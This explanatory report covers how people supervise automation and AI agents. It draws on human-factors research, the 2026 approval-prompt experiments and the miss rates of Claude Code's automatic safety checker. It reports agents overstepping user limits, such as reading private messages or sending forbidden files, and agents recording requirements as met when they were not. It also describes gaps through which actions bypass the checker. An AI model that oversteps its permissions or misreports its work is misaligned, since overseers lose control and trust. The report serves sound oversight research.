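Someone who notices a failure still has to work out what is going on. This takes what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing a system's present state and where it is heading. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and varied how much control the participants kept. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They thought awareness was lower most likely because participants had shifted from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route don't have to think through the information as they would if they were choosing it themselves.

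Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a 2014 meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised it and defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The lumberjack effect is that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

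The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by their degree of automation, then correlated that ranking with the results. A correlation of 1 means that every step up in automation raised the measured result, and −1 means that every step up lowered it.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
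| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. The workload figure narrowly missed statistical significance, and the awareness figure narrowly reached it. Results also varied between experiments. Endsley and Kiris's experiment gave −0.84 for both recovery and awareness, but in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a different control task, awareness (0.60) and workload (0.80) rose with automation and recovery hardly changed. The method also doesn't account for the size of each effect, so it shows that recovery tends to get worse but not how much longer people needed.

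The trade-off seemed sharpest where automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. Across the six experiments that spanned this boundary, the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six measured recovery, and the researchers who wrote the meta-analysis had run both.

If the boundary is real, it comes earlier than the three stages suggest. In supervised operation, the AI already chooses the change and the engineer only approves it, so some of the damage to people's ability to recover would begin with the first approval prompt, well before the AI acts alone. To avoid this, an operator could have the AI diagnose the congestion on the northern link but leave an engineer to write the change.

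### Students and licensed crews

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect. So the evidence in the meta-analysis that automation harms recovery comes entirely from students doing tasks they had recently learned.

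In a later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, the same two researchers (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with varying amounts of automation. The crews' awareness increased with more automation. Their workload and handling of failures showed none of the effects that the lumberjack idea predicts.

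Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, because the automation never failed. The fault was in a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system, and software that helps a crew manage such faults might well improve their response. They also objected that the awareness test asked which readings were important rather than what they were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

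The objection about the valve matters a good deal for networks. If a digger cuts a cable while the AI is still working properly, the engineer is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, whose results are mildly reassuring. But the nuclear experiment offers little guidance if the AI itself has loaded a bad routing policy, because then the automation has failed.

### Whether the middle stage is the hardest

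Semi-autonomous operation arguably gives people the worst job of the three, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. The engineer is still responsible for exceptions, but gets little practice at handling them and doesn't know when the next one will come. Bainbridge described such work as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to gain or keep the skills that the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

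The experiments support only part of this argument. If people were least able to recover at intermediate levels of automation, their performance after a failure should improve again as automation became complete. The meta-analysis instead found that this performance generally declined as automation increased, and Endsley and Kiris's results favoured intermediate levels over full automation. The meta-analysis also found no intermediate level that gave the benefits of automation without drawbacks.

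People therefore seem to recover worst from failures when automation is highest. The middle stage is hard mainly because the network operator still counts on people to recover. A network operator that moves to fully autonomous operation but keeps engineers on call as its last safeguard is also relying on them when they are probably least prepared.

Partially automated cars are an everyday example of the middle stage, since the car steers and brakes while the driver has to keep watching the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on these drivers as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

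### How long people take to resume control

Driving studies also provide the most detailed measurements of takeover time, the time a person needs to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

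Much of that range reflects what drivers chose to do. The longest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. In studies that tested both long and short time limits, drivers with the long limit took 1.35 seconds more on average. Times also depended on how ready drivers were. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, while having already taken over once in the experiment cut the time by one second.

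These averages are a poor guide to the risk of an accident, which depends on the slowest drivers. The averages usually exclude drivers who never reacted. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Fast responses can also be unsafe, as several studies found that drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a more recent review of 100 articles, also includes takeover times from the road. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues. That gap is a reason not to treat simulator times as exact, though the manufacturers' drivers may also have been more alert than ordinary motorists.

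Liang and colleagues also looked at how much warning drivers need in total. In the studies they compared, drivers first acted after 2.65 seconds on average, and the warning times those studies recommended gave them another 6 seconds to steady the car and deal with the hazard. More warning isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

An engineer's first command to a network is equivalent to a driver's first turn of the wheel. A network operator that records only how quickly its engineers log in after an alarm is measuring the easier part of the takeover.

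### What reduces the problem

Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment suggests that varying an automated system's reliability keeps people alert, but a network operator can hardly make its AI worse on purpose. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because people would stop trusting the system. She mentions a study in which computer assistance made results worse for a similar reason. The people using it still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

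Practice is more promising. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she wanted the training to teach general strategies for solving problems. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, which is some evidence that practice helps, although they may only have been expecting another request. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people on automation failures beforehand, so a well-trained control room might do better. Training is also expensive, and Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the most of it, because their operators see the fewest real failures to learn from.

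The meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm to recovery, but it included too few experiments to rule out such an effect. Bainbridge suggested that a display might be too easy to read, because operators who can take in its information without thinking may learn little about how the process works.

Earlier warnings can also help. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) found that drivers responded more safely when they were asked to take over earlier. A network can give an early warning only if it detects the problem early, and an AI that compensates for a developing fault makes early detection harder.

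### From the laboratory to a network control room

A driver's 2.72 seconds can't be converted into a figure for network engineers. The driver can see the hazard through the windscreen and has a few familiar controls. The engineer may need minutes or hours to work out which of many changes caused a fault, using readings from equipment in several cities.

Bainbridge's 15 to 30 minutes is probably a better guide, though it describes a habit in process plants, not a measured minimum. In the earlier example of the overloaded southern link, the engineer acted one minute too late to keep card payments working. If the engineer had first needed 15 minutes to understand what the network was doing, payments would have failed for 16 minutes.

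People can probably handle slower failures better. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and she thought manual shutdown was workable if a process could be left for several minutes while someone worked out what was happening. For failures that do their damage within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. By this reasoning, an engineer could handle a backup link that fills over an afternoon, but a route leak needs automatic limits in the router.

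Network engineers may recover from failures better than the students did, because they have colleagues, alarms and years of training, which most of the students lacked. But in these recovery tests, the automation stopped completely and participants had to do its task by hand. An AI agent with a wrong diagnosis may instead keep making changes that look reasonable, so engineers would probably take longer to notice the failure.

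Experiments that last a few hours also can't show what happens to skill over years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The engineers who now supervise AI systems mostly learned routing by writing policies themselves, but their successors may have done little except approve policies that an AI wrote.

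## Experiments on people who supervise AI agents

In 2026, several groups of researchers tested how well people catch AI agents' mistakes. The participants supervised agents that write software, search the web or handle email, and none of the experiments involved running a network. But like an engineer in supervised operation, the participants had to judge work that an AI had prepared, often from a few lines on a screen.

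### One dangerous command among harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent that edits programs and runs commands on a user's computer. The experiment compares people's answers to approval prompts with the decisions of a second AI model that automatically allows or blocks the agent's actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being assessed. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

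Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the checker allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let the other 110 through.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so more of them may have reached 50 prompts, which may explain some of the drop. But the drop also fits older research on complacency, and people approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts in everyday use.

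There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a control room. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while announcing that the checker would become the default for most of its subscribers. It is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The testers also worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer who would have to answer for an outage would probably read more carefully.

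The experiment also covered only one type of danger, a command that was clearly harmful as written, and did not measure whether people could recognise a subtle problem. A faulty routing policy may differ from a correct one by a single line, so even an attentive engineer could miss it.

The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. The best available figure is from an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. So it didn't get its results by blocking indiscriminately.

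### Why other experiments found more refusals

People did much better in two experiments outside Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

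| Experiment | Bad requests | What the prompt contained | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | The command | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | A plain description of the action | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | A short description of the action | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | The restriction, the agent's earlier steps and their combined effect | 75.8% |

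The most obvious difference between the experiments is how often requests were bad. People who see a bad request every two or three prompts have a reason to keep reading. On a well-run network, nearly all of the AI's proposals would presumably be sound, which is closer to Anthropic's set-up. However, the experiments also differed in their participants, prompts and the harm involved, and none varied the share of bad requests, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from how rare bad requests were.

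Hossain and colleagues did vary the prompt. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The same problem occurs in a network when an edit that is harmless by itself combines with one from an hour earlier to cause a route leak.

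With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps cut it to 33%. A fourth version gave the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in a sentence or two, and participants approved 24%. The last improvement is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

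Better prompts also took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the fullest one. At 600 changes an hour, as in the earlier example, the fullest prompt would require six reviewers instead of three, and they might still approve about a quarter of the bad changes.

Yan also tested rules set in advance, which resemble the limits in semi-autonomous operation. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still required approval. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

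All of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that blocked the least. When network engineers say they feel in control of an AI, this is therefore only weak evidence that they are in control.

### Tests that could not reveal the fault

Approving a command takes seconds, so people might do better with more time and better tools. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks each, in which an agent wrote the code. Participants could read the code, run it, edit it and question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks because of an error in two, and passed those checks despite a hidden defect in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

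Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although in 65 of the 71 they did at least one check that the task did not require.

One task shows why extensive checking achieved little. The agent had to add up members' charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, participants had to think about how the code could be wrong.

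The researchers traced each case to the point where it went wrong:

| What participants did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

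Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting these 43 failures. In 34 of them, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Skill also seemed to help, as beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

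After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often. Seeing a visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive.

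The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The pattern of failure probably applies more widely. For example, a network engineer might review a routing edit by confirming that its syntax is valid and that test traffic still flows, but neither check would reveal that the router now announces routes it should keep private.

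### A display that made people surer

If people check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent browses the web to complete tasks and keeps a record of its steps, with screenshots.

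In the first study, participants used the agent with its normal, very long record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step, and the flowchart, which showed the plan clearly, made such steps easy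 to miss.

For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list and linked each requirement and assumption to its evidence. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, though the study was too small for that difference to be meaningful. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old one.

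The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to this. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. A control room dashboard could mislead engineers in the same way if it turns green because the AI reports that its change worked. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem in their design by taking the facts from a separate record of the agent's actions.

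Together, the two projects suggest that a good display can save time, but its effect on accuracy remains uncertain. The rise in misplaced confidence fits Bainbridge's suspicion that a display can be too easy to read.

### Three failures, and which of them a checker repairs

Supervisors in these experiments failed in three ways: they didn't look, they looked at the wrong thing, or they misread what they found. Anthropic's testers probably failed mainly by not looking, since the danger was plain from the text. Of the 43 defects left unfixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, six were due to not looking, 28 to looking at the wrong thing and five to misreading. Replacing the human reviewer with an automated checker helps with each failure to a different extent.

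An automated checker largely solves the problem of supervisors failing to look, because its attention doesn't fade after 50 prompts, but it can only review the actions that reach it. Anthropic's checker skips edits to files inside the user's project, on the grounds that users can review those edits later. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 36.8% of the changes agents made in their test bypassed the checker in this way. If an operator kept its routing policies as files in such a project, the agent could rewrite them without any check until something tried to load them.

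A checker can also base its decision on the wrong information. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence it. However, a command's text often doesn't reveal its effects. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and the only copy of someone's work in another, depending on the files it calls on. Human reviewers have this problem too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 incident reports.

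*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the evidence given to a checker matters. It compared Claude Code's normal checking procedure with one that tries each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the checker a report of what changed. On tasks where the harm lay inside a tool that the command called, the share that ended in harm fell from 62.7% with the normal procedure to 6.9% with the new one. The same AI model made the decisions both times, so the improvement came from better evidence.

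Network operators can only partly adopt the idea of trying a change in an isolated copy first. An operator can load a routing edit into a simulated copy of its network and measure which links fill up. To predict the effects of a route leak, it would also have to model neighbouring networks without knowing all their policies. Wu and colleagues note a similar limit in their method, which can't undo effects that spread outside the isolated copy.

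A checker is least reliable at correcting an agent that has misread its instructions. Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the checker missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Likewise, if an engineer tells an AI to clear the congestion on the northern link, a checker has to decide whether that covers changing the routes that the router announces.

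### How often the checker misses

Published miss rates for Anthropic's checker run from about 6% to 81%, mostly because the tests posed very different problems.

The lowest figure, 5.7%, comes from a test in which Anthropic gave the checker 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the checker missed 12% of them. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell to 7% in a second test. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the checker to known examples. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

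Ji and colleagues found the highest figure, using 128 requests for routine work on software systems. They made the user's aim clear but deliberately left it ambiguous exactly which things the agent should change and how far it should go. The checker let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Even among the actions it reviewed, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. This test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic reported the strengthened version.

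In another set of 682 everyday programming tasks, Wu and colleagues found that 14.8% ended in harm with the checker and 19.7% without any approval step. They used a different company's model to make the checker's decisions, and the two runs used different agent software, so the results don't exactly measure Anthropic's product. They still suggest that a checker's benefit can be modest when the danger isn't visible in the command.

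The checker's performance seems to depend on how obvious the danger is. It stopped 89% of clearly dangerous commands but 19% of the unsafe actions that followed from ambiguous requests. Instructions to a network AI are often ambiguous in this way, because an intent states a goal and leaves the method open. People might also do badly on such requests. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared the checker with human reviewers, so their results don't show that an operator should go back to approving everything by hand.

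In its one comparison from real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This supports the checker, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work. In an outside assessment, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agrees that a checker is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but notes the 11% it didn't stop and asks for more independent confirmation.

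### What remains for people to approve

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in an earlier article it described the checker as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Almost any edit to routing policy on a backbone is such a change, so the advice amounts to keeping the northern link under supervised operation.

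A checker that clears routine changes would leave the engineer with fewer prompts, which should help if repetition is what wears people down. But one of Yan's groups worked in roughly this way, with disappointing results. An AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task, but participants still approved 46% of those seven.

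Those participants weren't engineers, and some of the actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, probably seemed helpful. The prompts also described each action in the same words as in the other groups. Explaining why the checker had referred an action might get a better answer, although a confident explanation could also mislead, as the green check marks may have done. For a routing edit, it would be safer to let the checker block the edit outright and to require an engineer's approval for any edit it allows. The engineer would need a forecast of the edit's effects that doesn't rely on the AI's own account, and enough time to test the most likely way it could be wrong.

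## How much control has already passed, and how supervision loosens in use

Most telecom operators still have people approve changes to their networks, though AI runs some individual tasks largely by itself. The NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), written by a group of mobile operators, puts most operators at Level 2 or 3 of TM Forum's scale and describes people in the loop "at least for approvals".

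Levels cover only the control that operators formally hand over. People also give up control informally, by switching off approval prompts or no longer reading them. The best records of this come from the use of AI agents that write software.

### Where networks stand in 2026

TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies for a report it published in March 2026. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026), 21% said their company operated at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

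Other estimates are lower than the NGMN Alliance's. By May, TM Forum was putting the industry between Levels 1.5 and 2.1, according to ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026). A 2025 survey in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* gave an average of 1.9, with 6% of operators reporting Level 4. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* puts most operators at Level 1 to 2 across everything they run. An Accenture study, also cited by Fierce Network, put 79% at Level 0 or 1.

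Some of this spread probably comes from asking people to give a whole company a single level. To answer, they have to average dozens of tasks, which they may weight differently. But every estimate puts the typical network well below Level 4.

Operators are aiming much higher than this. Telecoms Tech News reports that 81% aim for Level 4 or above by 2030, though only 22% in Accenture's study expected to get there by then. The NGMN Alliance lists what operators still need for Level 4 at commercial scale, including secure identities for agents, auditable records of what agents do, simulated copies of the network for checking changes, and practical ways for people to stay in or on the loop.

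### What a Level 4 certificate covers

By November 2026, TM Forum had awarded 53 Level 4 certificates to 20 operators, up from 15 at six operators, and 87% of them were in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026).

An operator can hold these certificates and still have a low average, because each certificate covers one task in one part of a network. Suppose an operator divides its work into 40 such tasks, reaches Level 4 in two and stays at Level 2 in the other 38. It can announce two Level 4 certificates, but its average is 2.1.

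A certificate may not cover a whole task. In Malaysia, Digital Nasional Berhad and Ericsson obtained one for three of the five categories of radio network fault. The company says these make up 98% of day-to-day incidents, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). The other 2% could still include some of the most serious faults, since a count of incidents doesn't show how many customers each one affects.

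Bain's figures show which tasks operators have automated most. Since 2024, 45 operators have used TM Forum's evaluation tool to rate themselves on at least one task.

| Task | Average level |
|---|---|
| Saving energy | 3.9 |
| Checking and maintaining service quality | 3.9 |
| Optimising the network (few ratings) | 3.9 |
| Managing faults | 2.7 |
| Managing changes to equipment and configuration | 1.9 |

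The edit to routing policy on the northern link belongs in the last row. Operators have automated this kind of work least, which is somewhat reassuring because it can do some of the widest damage. However, Bain attributes the low score to old support systems, equipment from many vendors and data scattered across departments, rather than to caution. As operators fix those problems, they may automate configuration changes whether or not their supervision has improved.

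Operators also have a reason to want more automation. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes the vast majority of network outages to human error during change management, and argues that automation could eliminate many of these errors. That is plausible for a mistyped address but less clear for errors of judgement. Automated configuration can also cause failures, as it did in Cloudflare's route leak in January 2026.

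### Claims, certificates and measurements

Operators' own ratings are the weakest evidence of a network's level. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and high-level and is working on improvements. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), an executive at Blue Planet, which sells network automation software, says that operators publicly claim to be between Levels 3 and 4, but that one extremely large North American carrier has privately acknowledged being between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet benefits if operators think they have a long way to go, but its account fits the surveys.

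Before issuing a certificate, TM Forum's reviewers compare the score an operator claims with evidence the operator supplies. TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on the Philippine operator Globe shows how lenient this review can be. To get full marks on one question, a system had to use "intelligent models" to predict when a fault would occur. For security faults, Globe's system looked up the stored expiry date of a security certificate, a type of digital credential, and warned the operator beforehand. The reviewers accepted this as meeting the core requirement, although such a warning, while useful, only requires checking a date.

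Measurements on live networks are new. In March 2026, TM Forum (2026) announced a partnership with a Chinese government research academy that lets operators in China support their ratings with tests on live networks. China Unicom completed the first such commercial test of a core network, the central part that connects calls and data sessions. It scored 3.8 for fault management and succeeded in 98.3% of its diagnoses, according to the company's release, *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

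This is better evidence than a self-assessment because it comes from the network's operating data. At that rate, 17 of every 1,000 diagnoses fail. The figure doesn't show how serious the failures were, or whether the system acted on the failed diagnoses before anyone noticed.

None of these scores measures how quickly people could take back control, either. Telecoms Tech News cites the closest thing to evidence on this, a finding by the research firm TeckNexus that none of the 50 operators it tracks has removed the human reviewer from exception handling. But those reviewers may still lack the practice or time to intervene.

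### From advice to direct control

China Mobile has handed over more control than most operators. In 2023, its Guangdong subsidiary processed 30,000 fault tickets a month for the links that connect mobile masts to the rest of the network. Specialists spent an average of 45 minutes on each, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*. That comes to 22,500 hours a month, or full-time work for about 140 people.

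China Mobile worked with the equipment maker Huawei to build assistants for staff in particular roles, and agents that each handle one kind of work, such as faults or customer complaints. They combine a large AI model with smaller specialised ones. China Mobile tried them in two provinces for more than a year before it began to introduce them nationwide. During the first rollout in Hangzhou, more than 100 maintenance engineers used the system daily and closed over 8,000 tickets a month. That is roughly 80 tickets per engineer, or four each working day, so people were still heavily involved.

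China Mobile wants to go further and run what the industry calls a dark NOC, a network operations centre whose critical functions need no human oversight. By its own figures, faults and complaints now take about 30% less time to resolve, and it has saved the work of 5,500 people a year, three quarters of it in network operations. If the savings come from specialists who used to diagnose faults by hand, China Mobile will have fewer people able to take over when the agents fail.

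An older example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind described a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators decided whether to apply each recommendation. By 2018, the system applied the settings itself, partly because operators found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

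Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety constraints. A separate control system on site then checked those settings against its own limits. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional automatic rules at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began.

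Google gave the AI direct control of data-centre cooling because human approval had become a burden, but it also set limits that didn't depend on anyone paying attention. Cooling also allows more time to catch mistakes than many networks do. A data centre usually takes some minutes to overheat, whereas a bad routing policy can start to drop traffic within seconds.

After such a move, a system can make more changes than people could approve. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers in the United States connected, the company's technology chief said at an industry event covered by Fierce Network. At two minutes each, reviewing them would have taken 1,000 hours. The adjustments may well have kept people in touch during an emergency, which is a strong argument for not requiring approval.

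### What users do with approval prompts

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that users stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and step in only when needed. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces these findings.

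Claude Code's longest stretches of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Growth was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually extending their trust and not just responding to better models. Anthropic cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time.

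Anthropic published further figures in August 2026:

| What users of Claude Code did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved the action in a prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Started with approval prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Had written a rule that let some commands run without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had ever switched prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |

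The rules are often far broader than they look. According to Anthropic, 43% of users have rules that allow an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Someone who allows the Python interpreter has in practice approved almost any action, though they may think they have approved only one familiar tool. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

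In a network, a similar rule might let an AI run any script in a certain folder without asking. An engineer might write the rule to get rid of a tedious prompt, but it would also move the AI from supervised to semi-autonomous operation without anyone reviewing that decision.

Employers have reasons to accept this. Anthropic reports that business users who let its automatic checker replace the prompts complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that choose the checker may differ in other ways. The payroll company Gusto adopted the checker because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards turning off all checks. In such a case, requiring approval for everything can leave an organisation with less supervision than a looser rule would.

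If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user may not have been following the work, and now has to judge an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions. Bainbridge expected people to handle this kind of sudden takeover badly.

### Carelessness or better-aimed supervision

People who approve 97% of prompts may have stopped paying attention, or they may be saving their attention for decisions where it does more good.

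The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users approve actions carelessly, because it would be the right rate if 97 of every 100 actions were sound. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier rate of 93%. The difference could mean that agents have improved, that users have become less careful or that different people now use the product. But when Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in testers' sessions, most testers approved it, so at least some approvals are careless.

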